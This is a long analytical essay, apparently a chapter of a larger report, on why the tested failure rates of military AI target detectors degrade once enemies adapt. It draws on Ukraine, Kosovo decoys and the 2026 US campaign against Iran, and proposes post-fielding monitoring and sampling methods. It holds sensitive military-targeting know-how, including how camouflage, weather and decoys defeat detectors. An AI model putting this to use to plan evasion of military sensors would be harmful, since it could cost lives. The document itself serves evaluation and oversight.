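In the formula p = Σ P(x) · F(x), P describes how the component is used and F describes the component itself. The calculation treats them as independent, which is roughly true of a telephone service. If anything, subscribers stop using a function that keeps failing, which makes failures rarer. An enemy instead avoids inputs the detector handles well, which makes failures more common.

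*Performative Prediction* (2020) formalized this kind of dependence. It writes the distribution as D(θ), the data that a model with parameters θ encounters once deployed. Each system then has its own profile, and a failure probability is still meaningful, but a profile recorded before fielding describes an enemy that has not yet faced the system. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) studies how well a model's measured performance carries over to the distribution that its own deployment causes.

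Retraining may not end the problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a cycle in which developers retrain on the new data, deployment shifts the data again, and the model in service is out of date each time.

*Performative Prediction* predicts the shift by assuming that people change their inputs when they would gain more than they lose by doing so. It applies this idea to credit scoring, where applicants can alter details on a form without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, driving a tank under trees changes how it looks but not what it is. But a lender sees new applicants every month and can learn how they respond, while an army in peacetime cannot watch its enemy respond to a detector it has not yet used.

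### A game with two conditions

Suppose an army's old sensors missed 50% of enemy vehicles in the open and 57% under cover, while its new detector misses 2% in the open and 30% under cover. Hiding raised a vehicle's chance of being missed by 7 percentage points with the old sensors, and raises it by 28 with the new detector.

Hiding also carries a penalty, because covered routes are slower and trucks get stuck on them. The penalty can be measured in the same points. A penalty of 10 means the enemy takes the covered route only if this raises its chance of getting through unseen by more than 10 points. If the penalties for different trips are spread evenly from 0 to 35, the enemy hides on 7/35, or 20%, of its trips before the detector arrives and on 28/35, or 80%, afterwards. The enemy doesn't need to know the percentages, as long as it notices which trucks come back.

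With the old mix of trips, the new detector would miss 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6% of vehicles. After the enemy adapts, it would miss 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%, even though it works as well in each condition as it did in testing. Peacetime weights are biased towards conditions where detection is easy, because the enemy has had no reason to avoid them.

The same bias can mislead developers about which improvement to make:

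| Detector | Misses in the open | Misses under cover | Miss rate predicted from the old mix | Trips under cover after the enemy adapts | Miss rate after the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 30% | 7.6% | 80% | 24.4% |
| Improved in the open | 1% | 30% | 6.8% | 83% | 25.0% |
| Improved under cover | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 23% | 3.8% |

Halving the misses in the open makes the overall rate slightly worse because the enemy then moves a few more vehicles under cover. Improving detection under cover both finds more hidden vehicles and gives the enemy less reason to hide them.

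This is a good argument for reporting the worst condition separately. No mix of the two conditions can push the original detector's miss rate above 30%, so a buyer who knows that figure doesn't need to forecast the enemy's behaviour. The limit holds only if the miss rate under cover stays at 30% and the enemy finds no third condition, because the failure rate on untested kinds of input could be as high as 100%.

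Testers also need plenty of images of every condition to measure the worst-condition failure rate accurately. Suppose a detector's true failure rate is 10% in each of ten conditions, and testers try 30 images of each. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 19%, because the worst result is usually partly bad luck. Testers can correct for this by collecting new images of the worst-scoring condition and reporting the failure rate on those alone.

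### How quickly tactics changed in Ukraine

Around the eastern city of Pokrovsk, Ukraine relied on large numbers of drones to find and strike attackers before they reached its lines. The Institute for the Study of War reports that by late 2024 the drones had made large armoured attacks ineffective. Russia then tried small assaults on motorcycles, golf carts and buggies. When newer Ukrainian drones made these assaults difficult too, Russia turned to small groups of soldiers who slipped between Ukrainian positions and hid until reinforcements came. In August 2026, *Glide bomb then infiltrate. This is Russia's new way of war* (Axe, 2026) described Russia's old tactics as artillery and tanks and its new ones as glide bombs and infiltrators.

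People watched most of the drone video, some of them using software, so this is evidence about surveillance as a whole and does not isolate the effect of a learned component. But a vehicle detector that developers had tested mainly on tanks would have faced very different targets two years later. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone whose software steers it for the last 500 metres to a target the pilot has chosen. Its neural network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise "vehicles, light-armored vehicles, tanks, and flying objects", according to the head of the test team. This list, which may be incomplete, does not include people on foot.

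The attackers also timed their movements to the weather. A senior Ukrainian officer said 30 to 40 Russians could get into Pokrovsk when rain or fog hampered the drones, and no more than 10 in fair weather. If these are daily figures and one day in five is rainy or foggy, about 47% of the infiltrators arrive on those days. A planner who weighted test conditions by weather records would give rain and fog 20%. The Institute for the Study of War says the weather contributed to the Russian advance but was not decisive.

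In an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, Axe describes how long one such advantage lasted. From October 2025, Russian vehicles advanced under thick fog, because most Ukrainian drones still carried daylight cameras. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. Russia's average gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. The camera change was probably not the only reason for the fall. Ukraine's response also changed the inputs, since any recogniser on those drones that had been trained on daylight pictures would now have received thermal ones.

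The best-known figures on guided weapons come from congressional testimony by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, said that Excalibur, a precision artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. These are the durations that he and CEPA give:

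| What stopped working, or needed changing | How long it lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur's guidance | Six weeks | Patt |
| A military radio's settings | About three months | Patt |
| A new weapon at its peak | About two weeks | Patt |
| Attacks by vehicles under fog | A few weeks | CEPA |
| Drone and counter-drone designs | Two weeks to three months | CEPA |

The timings are rough. Defense One (2024) quoted Patt in the same month as saying that Excalibur's decline took "a few months" and that radios lasted about three weeks, figures he took from Jack Watling, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London. None of them is for an image recogniser, and jamming a shell's guidance is a different task from hiding a truck. They are still short compared with a test programme. If tactics change every three months, a test that takes six months to plan, run and report will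 describe tactics the enemy has already replaced.

### Decoys and civilian traffic in Kosovo

Serbian forces also deceived NATO aircraft during the 78-day bombing campaign in Kosovo in 1999. Business Insider describes dummy tanks made of milk-carton material, with trays of sun-warmed water inside to imitate the heat of a running vehicle. A senior US defence official told reporters that the extent of the deception was a big surprise.

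Nobody has established how often it worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) reports that only 25 of 1,102 confirmed strikes, about 2%, had hit decoys. But NATO had thrown out nearly half of the pilots' reports because no second source supported them, and strikes on decoys may have been more common among those. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the article, had also worked as a consultant to the Air Force on the campaign. The tank counts disagree even more widely:

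| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns hit |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 |

A planner who hoped to take an error rate from this war would therefore have to choose between counts that differ about ninefold.

Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. He flew 28 missions and made 73 strikes, but attacked a moving vehicle only once, on 8 April. The Serbs avoided attack by moving at night or under cloud, or by driving confiscated civilian cars, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking. Lambeth (2001), in *Operation Allied Force*, adds that Serbian air defences kept NATO aircraft at 15,000 feet or higher, where pilots sometimes struggled to tell military convoys from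 refugees. Shortly before Haun's strike on 8 April, a radar aircraft had sent him towards a 50-vehicle convoy that turned out to be refugees.

Haun argues that bombing decoys didn't make the pilots naive, because when targets are rare and bombs plentiful, it is better to waste a few bombs than to let a real tank escape. That reasoning is weaker for air defence in Ukraine, where each weapon is expensive. Since 2024, Russia has mixed foam and plywood drones into its salvos, with a lens that makes them look like armed Shaheds on radar. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts the price of these decoys below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Maurin also cites media reports that the decoys made up half of the swarms.

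A classifier that misidentifies 2% of armed drones and 40% of decoys would have an overall error rate of 5.8% if one drone in ten is a decoy, and 21% if half are. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk and founded a company that develops decoys, expects a new decoy to work best on first exposure, before the other side has trained its software on confirmed examples. Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

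### Whether anyone can forecast the enemy's choices

One objection is that no profile written before a war can support a numerical estimate of wartime performance. The 95% in a confidence bound refers to repeated random draws, and an enemy's decision to use motorcycles is not a random draw. Nobody can say in what share of possible wars Russia would have made that decision. At Pokrovsk the main form of attack changed at least twice in about a year, so even a forecast that correctly predicted motorcycles would soon have been wrong.

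This argument is strong against a single precise forecast but weaker against a range, because the enemy's choices have drawbacks that intelligence staff can study. They may not know what a commander will decide, but they can count roads, forests, recovery vehicles and fuel trucks. In the two-condition game, they need to estimate the penalty for hiding. If the highest penalty is 56 points instead of 35, the enemy hides on half of its trips and the detector misses 16% of vehicles. If it is 28 points or less, the enemy always hides and the detector misses 30%. Even a poor estimate of the penalty gives a more useful miss rate than the 7.6% predicted from the old mix.

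Intelligence staff can also start by assuming that the enemy is competent. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* explains how troops should use decoys, false positions and imitation radio signals to mislead an enemy's reconnaissance. Giving decoys a weight of zero in a threat profile means assuming that the enemy will neglect a technique the Army teaches its own soldiers.

An opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy in a test, can supply better evidence if its commander is free to choose tactics and tries to win, because its choices then respond to the actual system. Testers should tell the opposing force after each trial which vehicles the detector found, and continue until its tactics stop changing. Suppose it sends 80% of its vehicles through the open in the first trial, then 50%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The detector's miss rate averages 18.8% over all five trials and 24.4% over the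 last two. The 24.4% figure is the better forecast for an enemy that has had time to learn.

Such weights also have limits. The JLTV user test ran in 96-hour scenarios, which might be long enough for the changes Haun saw in Kosovo but not for a new type of drone or camera to reach the front. Drivers in an exercise also risk nothing by crossing open ground. One opposing commander provides only one example of how an enemy might adapt, however many vehicles take part, so testers would learn more from several commanders with fewer vehicles each.

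### When the worst condition is too pessimistic

A buyer who ignores forecasts and compares detectors only by their worst condition can make a bad purchase. Suppose a rival to the original detector misses 25% of vehicles both in the open and under cover. Its worst miss rate is 25%, compared with 30% for the original, so it appears safer. But the enemy gains nothing by hiding from it, and can drive in the open and still have a 25% chance of getting through unseen.

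Against the original detector, the enemy hides on 80% of its trips. It gets through unseen on 30% of these but loses an average of 14 points by using cover, which leaves an average of 16 points per hidden trip. On the other 20% of trips it stays in the open and gets 2. Its average across all trips is 13.2 points, about half of what it gets against the rival. The original detector is a much better purchase because it forces the enemy onto slow roads even when it fails to find the trucks.

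Haun similarly argues that a low tank count may mean that air attack had deterred the Serbs from using their tanks. In Kosovo this achieved little, because NATO had ruled out a ground attack and the Serbs could leave their tanks hidden while they continued ethnic cleansing with rifles and stolen cars. If they had also faced NATO troops, they would have had to bring their forces together, where aircraft could find them. A detector's miss rate therefore depends partly on how much the enemy loses by hiding, which depends in part on what the attacker's other forces are doing.

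A commander deciding whether a particular wood is empty needs the 30% figure, because any vehicle in that wood is already under cover. The enemy's average behaviour elsewhere does not improve the detector's chance of finding it.

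## Checking the profile after fielding

Before a war, planners can only forecast which images a detector will receive. Once troops start using it, analysts can check whether the failure rate from testing still holds. They compare the mix of incoming images with the mix assumed in calculating that rate, then label a random sample of the incoming images to measure the failure rate directly.

### Logging the inputs

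Analysts can first compare field images with the assumed profile, without knowing whether the detector was right. A drone's log records the time, place, altitude and camera, and anyone looking at a picture can see whether there is snow on the ground. Suppose the developers of the invented detector claimed a failure rate of 2.5%, assuming that 1% of images show snow. Analysts take 20 field images, each from a different flight, and treat two or more with snow as a warning. If the assumed mix is right, they have a 1.7% chance of a false warning. If 20% of images show snow, as in the winter war, they have a 93% chance of noticing the change.

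Analysts can then replace the forecast weights with the logged shares. With the failure rates from the test, the winter mix gives an overall failure rate of 8.9%, before anyone has checked the model's outputs in the field. This estimate takes more images than the warning does. If 4 of 20 images show snow, the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 44%, while 200 of 1,000 narrow the range to 18% to 23%.

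The log has to include images on which the detector raised no alarm. If a drone sends back only its detections, any snow-covered tanks that the detector mistook for rocks will be missing from the log. The drone can store a random sample of frames instead of all of them. A two-hour flight at 30 frames a second produces 216,000 frames, and keeping one in 10,000 leaves about 22.

Even a perfect log of inputs records only how often each condition occurs. If the enemy hangs white nets over its vehicles, the detector fails more often in snow, but the share of snow images stays the same.

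### Labelling a random sample

To catch that kind of change, someone has to look at randomly chosen field images and decide what each one shows. Suppose analysts label 100 images and agree beforehand to reject the 2.5% claim if the detector failed on six or more. They might also choose a smaller or larger sample:

| Labelled images | Reject the claim at | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 2.5% | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 8.9% |
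|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 failures | 3.6% | 66% |
| 100 | 6 failures | 4.0% | 89% |
| 200 | 10 failures | 3.0% | 99% |

A hundred images are enough here because the gap is so large. If the true rate were 5%, twice the claimed rate, a test on 100 images would detect the difference only 38% of the time. The images also need to come from many flights, because frames from the same flight are not independent.

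Analysts who repeat the check every week for a year have an 88% chance of rejecting a true claim at least once. They can guard against this by drawing a second 100 images whenever the first sample fails and rejecting the claim only if both samples fail. The yearly chance of a false rejection then falls to about 8%. If the true rate is 8.9%, both samples still fail 79% of the time.

### Which outcomes leave a record

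Armies rarely have a representative sample of wartime inputs with checked outcomes. They check outcomes mainly for the objects they attacked, and a vehicle the detector missed usually leaves no record.

Suppose 100 enemy vehicles pass under a detector that finds 70 of them and raises 30 false alarms. Crews dismiss 20 of the false alarms and attack the other 10 along with the 70 vehicles. Reviews of all 80 attacks would find 10 mistakes, or 12.5%. A worse detector finds only 35 of the 100 vehicles and raises 15 false alarms, of which crews dismiss 10. Reviews of its 40 attacks would find 5 mistakes, also 12.5%, even though it missed 65 vehicles and the first detector missed 30.

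Reviews of attacks can also be slow or incomplete. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes US strikes in Iraq whose targets Project Maven had helped identify. Reports at the time put the number of civilians killed at up to three, and the Department of Defense admitted one civilian casualty in a later review.

Analysts can estimate the miss rate by searching a sample of video themselves, without seeing the detector's output, and counting how many of the vehicles they find the detector also found. This works even if the analysts miss some vehicles, provided that the vehicles they miss are no harder for the detector than the rest. In practice, both will struggle with camouflage. Suppose 60 of 100 vehicles are in the open and 40 under nets:

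| | Found in the open | Found under nets | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 90% | 10% | 58 |
| Analysts | 95% | 25% | 67 |

The detector would find about 52 of the 67 vehicles that the analysts found, so the analysts would estimate that it finds 78% of vehicles when it really finds 58%.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, reports that its automated system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time in drone video. The ministry gives no method, and nobody can count all enemy targets, so the 70% may be a share of only the targets that people also found. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The two figures may describe different systems, but leaving out targets that people missed would produce a gap in this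 direction.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since labels are scarce, researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. Each method assumes that something stays the same.

If only the mix of classes changes, analysts can estimate the new mix from the alarm rate. The detector in an earlier example raises an alarm on 90% of military vehicles and 5% of other objects. If it raises alarms on 6.7% of objects over a town, the military share is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%, which means 27% of the alarms are correct. But suppose that at harvest time the military share stays at 2% while farm machines double the false alarm rate to 10%. The overall alarm rate rises to 11.6%, and the same calculation would give a military share of 7.8% and imply that 60% of alarms are correct, when the true figure is 16%.

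Another method estimates accuracy from the detector's own confidence scores. The simplest version takes the average score as the accuracy, which can be badly wrong. The Air Force's targeting algorithm was 90% confident and right about a quarter of the time. A better version uses the labelled test images to set a cut-off. The invented detector failed on 75 of its 3,000 test images, so analysts choose the score that exactly 75 test images fall below. The share of field images below that score is the estimated failure rate. If low scores are as common as failures in every condition, this gives exactly 8.9% for the winter war. If the detector is confidently wrong in snow, so that only 5% of snow images score below the cut-off, the estimate is about 4%.

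Baek and colleagues found a partial solution to a problem they had noted, that the straight line between old and new accuracy can't be placed without labels. Where accuracy follows such a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels. Suppose pairs of networks that disagree on 5% of test images disagree on 12.5% of field images, and pairs that disagree on 10% disagree on 18.5%. These points lie on the line with a slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, so a detector that failed on 1% of test images should fail on about 5.2% of field images. The method is weakest where all the networks have learned the same shortcut, such as treating mud as a sign of a tank, because they will then agree on the same wrong answers.

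All of these methods fail when the correct answers change but the images don't. In the earlier example of rocket launchers hidden in civilian trucks, the images look the same, so the scores and agreement rates stay the same while the failure rate rises. Label-free estimates can help decide which images to label first, but they cannot replace the labels.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoDM 5000.101, whose rules on test data appear in an earlier section, also covers the period after fielding:

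- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system, to identify changes in its design or environment that may require new operational tests. It must also list the performance measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and the threat change.
- The programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger tests and reports after fielding.
- Test organisations must support safeguards such as automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
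- They must also "enable timely detection of data drift", which means a change in the incoming data.

The manual sets no sample size, threshold or deadline, so one programme could adopt "six failures in 100 labelled images" as a trigger while another could promise to review performance as needed. Drift detection alone would catch the extra snow but not the white nets.

The manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the language models that US forces now use in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The monitoring rules come from the departmental manual, so the board could presumably waive them. The office that wrote the manual has lost most of its staff.

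### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also have a runtime check, a separate piece of software that rejects inputs outside the tested conditions. Some checks are simple and, for example, reject images taken above the highest altitude in the test. Others measure how far an image lies from the training data, but that distance only weakly predicted errors in the experiments described earlier.

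Suppose a check makes the invented detector refuse every snow image. In the winter war it then answers 80% of the images and fails on 3.6% of those. This is a claim about a different profile, and the effect on the whole mission depends on what happens to the refused 20%:

| What happens to the snow images | Failures as a share of all images |
|---|---|
| The detector answers them, with no check | 8.9% |
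| An analyst labels them and gets 10% wrong | 4.9% |
| An analyst labels them and gets 30% wrong | 8.9% |
| Nobody looks at them | 22.9% |

A supplier who reports only the 3.6% would make the check look like an improvement in every case. The analyst now sees only snowy images, so an error rate measured on ordinary images doesn't apply, and the analyst's error rate also needs a separate test.

Refusals arrive in bursts. If the detector receives 3,000 images an hour and an analyst needs ten seconds for each refused one, refusing every image with snow creates five minutes of work an hour when snow appears in 1% of images, as in the original test. If that share rises to 20% during a winter offensive, the work rises to 100 minutes an hour, and a tired crew may switch the check off.

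Real checks also make mistakes. A check that refuses 90% of snow images and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would leave a failure rate of about 4.3% on the accepted images, if the snow images it accepts are typical. They may not be, because a check that judges the image itself accepts the snow images that look most familiar. Refusals can also change what the enemy does, because drivers who notice that drones rarely react to them in snowy woods have a new reason to drive there.

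### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has gone furthest in turning field images into shared data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds about 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA, the country's battle-management system, and the defence ministry keeps adding new ones. In January 2026, Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* described a second platform, the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms. The ministry reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 companies already use it.

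Allies have followed. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain on 24 August, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Denmark's military AI centre has also signed an access agreement (Teige, *Danish Military Joins Ukraine's AI Lab*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry has a similar domestic platform, which more than 40 organisations have joined, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

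The conditions of access affect how well these data can support a claim. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. A three-month delay does no harm when a model is learning what a T-72 looks like, but it would hide a change of tactics that lasted only a few weeks.

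The frames are also not a random sample of what drones saw, because the ministry adds data that have practical value in combat, which favours images with targets in them. A false alarm rate measured on these frames would therefore be a poor guide to the rate over empty fields. A buyer can still measure how fast a model's performance decays by training it on frames from before a certain date and testing it on later ones.

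The data come from Ukraine's war, but partners may want to use a detector elsewhere. Antoniuk reports that Britain expects to use the first technology from the partnership at a defence facility at home, to guard against protesters and people gathering intelligence. Conditions there are very different from those on the Donetsk front, and only labelled images from British bases could show whether a model trained on the Ukrainian data works at them.

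### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and is the largest known use of AI in targeting by American forces. They relied on the Maven Smart System, a planning tool that grew out of Project Maven and that Central Command used together with Anthropic's language model Claude. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) and Breaking Defense give most of the official figures:

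| Public figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Volume | Kane and Chaudhry |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Volume | Breaking Defense |
| Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Speed | The Washington Institute |
| Threat warnings reach aircrews in 2–3 seconds, down from 20–30 minutes | Speed | The Washington Institute |
| Monthly use up 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones | Use | Breaking Defense |

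None of these is a failure rate. Press coverage of the campaign has repeated the 60% accuracy figure for Maven, but that figure dates from 2024 and covers only recognizing objects in images, which is one part of choosing a target.

The best-known error came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Accounts of the cause conflict. O'Connor cites media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Former officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points to flaws in the military's target databases and a missed note that the building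 was a school. If The Decoder's account is right, testing an image recogniser would not have exposed the problem.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Lawmakers quoted by KEYT said that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since.

Investigations that follow a public outcry can't give a failure rate, because the cases aren't a random sample. If the Pentagon investigated a random 299 of the 13,000 strikes and found no wrong targets, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%, or about 130 wrong targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

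The people who check may also face consequences for unwelcome results. KEYT, relying on an unnamed source, reports that a Defense Intelligence Agency analysis undermined President Trump's descriptions of effectiveness and upset the White House. The agency's director, Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post.

### Claims with conditions and an end date

A claim is more honest if it includes the conditions under which it holds. For the invented detector, it might read: "This version, with the camera used in testing, fails on at most about 5% of images if towns make up at most 20% of them and snow at most 5%. This claim is valid until 1 March." The 5% is the failure rate for the worst mix allowed, 0.75 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%. If the true rate in snow were 49%, the top of its confidence interval, the overall rate would be about 6%.

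Analysts can check the first two conditions from the log every day. The end date covers changes that the log doesn't show, such as the white nets, and planners should set it according to how quickly the enemy has been adapting. A fresh labelled sample can renew the claim, but 100 images are too few to do so alone, since five failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of 10%. Analysts could pool several recent samples, but the pool would then include older tactics.

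When the army moves the detector to a new theatre, it can reintroduce it in stages. At first the detector runs without showing crews its output. Then crews see the output and check every detection, and only after that do they act on some detections unchecked. Lt. Gen. Shanahan's plan to refine Maven during the first five days of any deployment was an early version of this. An army with 20 drone flights a day can collect one image from each of 100 flights in five days, and an analyst who spends a minute on each image can label them all in under two hours.

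Commanders may object that war leaves no time even for this. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, and the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry reply that rushing the evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. Operators in Somalia did this when they disconnected the first Maven software.

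The United States also chose the day the Iran campaign began, and an attacker can label a sample of reconnaissance images from the new theatre before the first strike. The objection is much stronger for a country that comes under surprise attack. It would have to use the detector from the first hour, with people checking its detections, and draw its first labelled sample from the opening days of the war.
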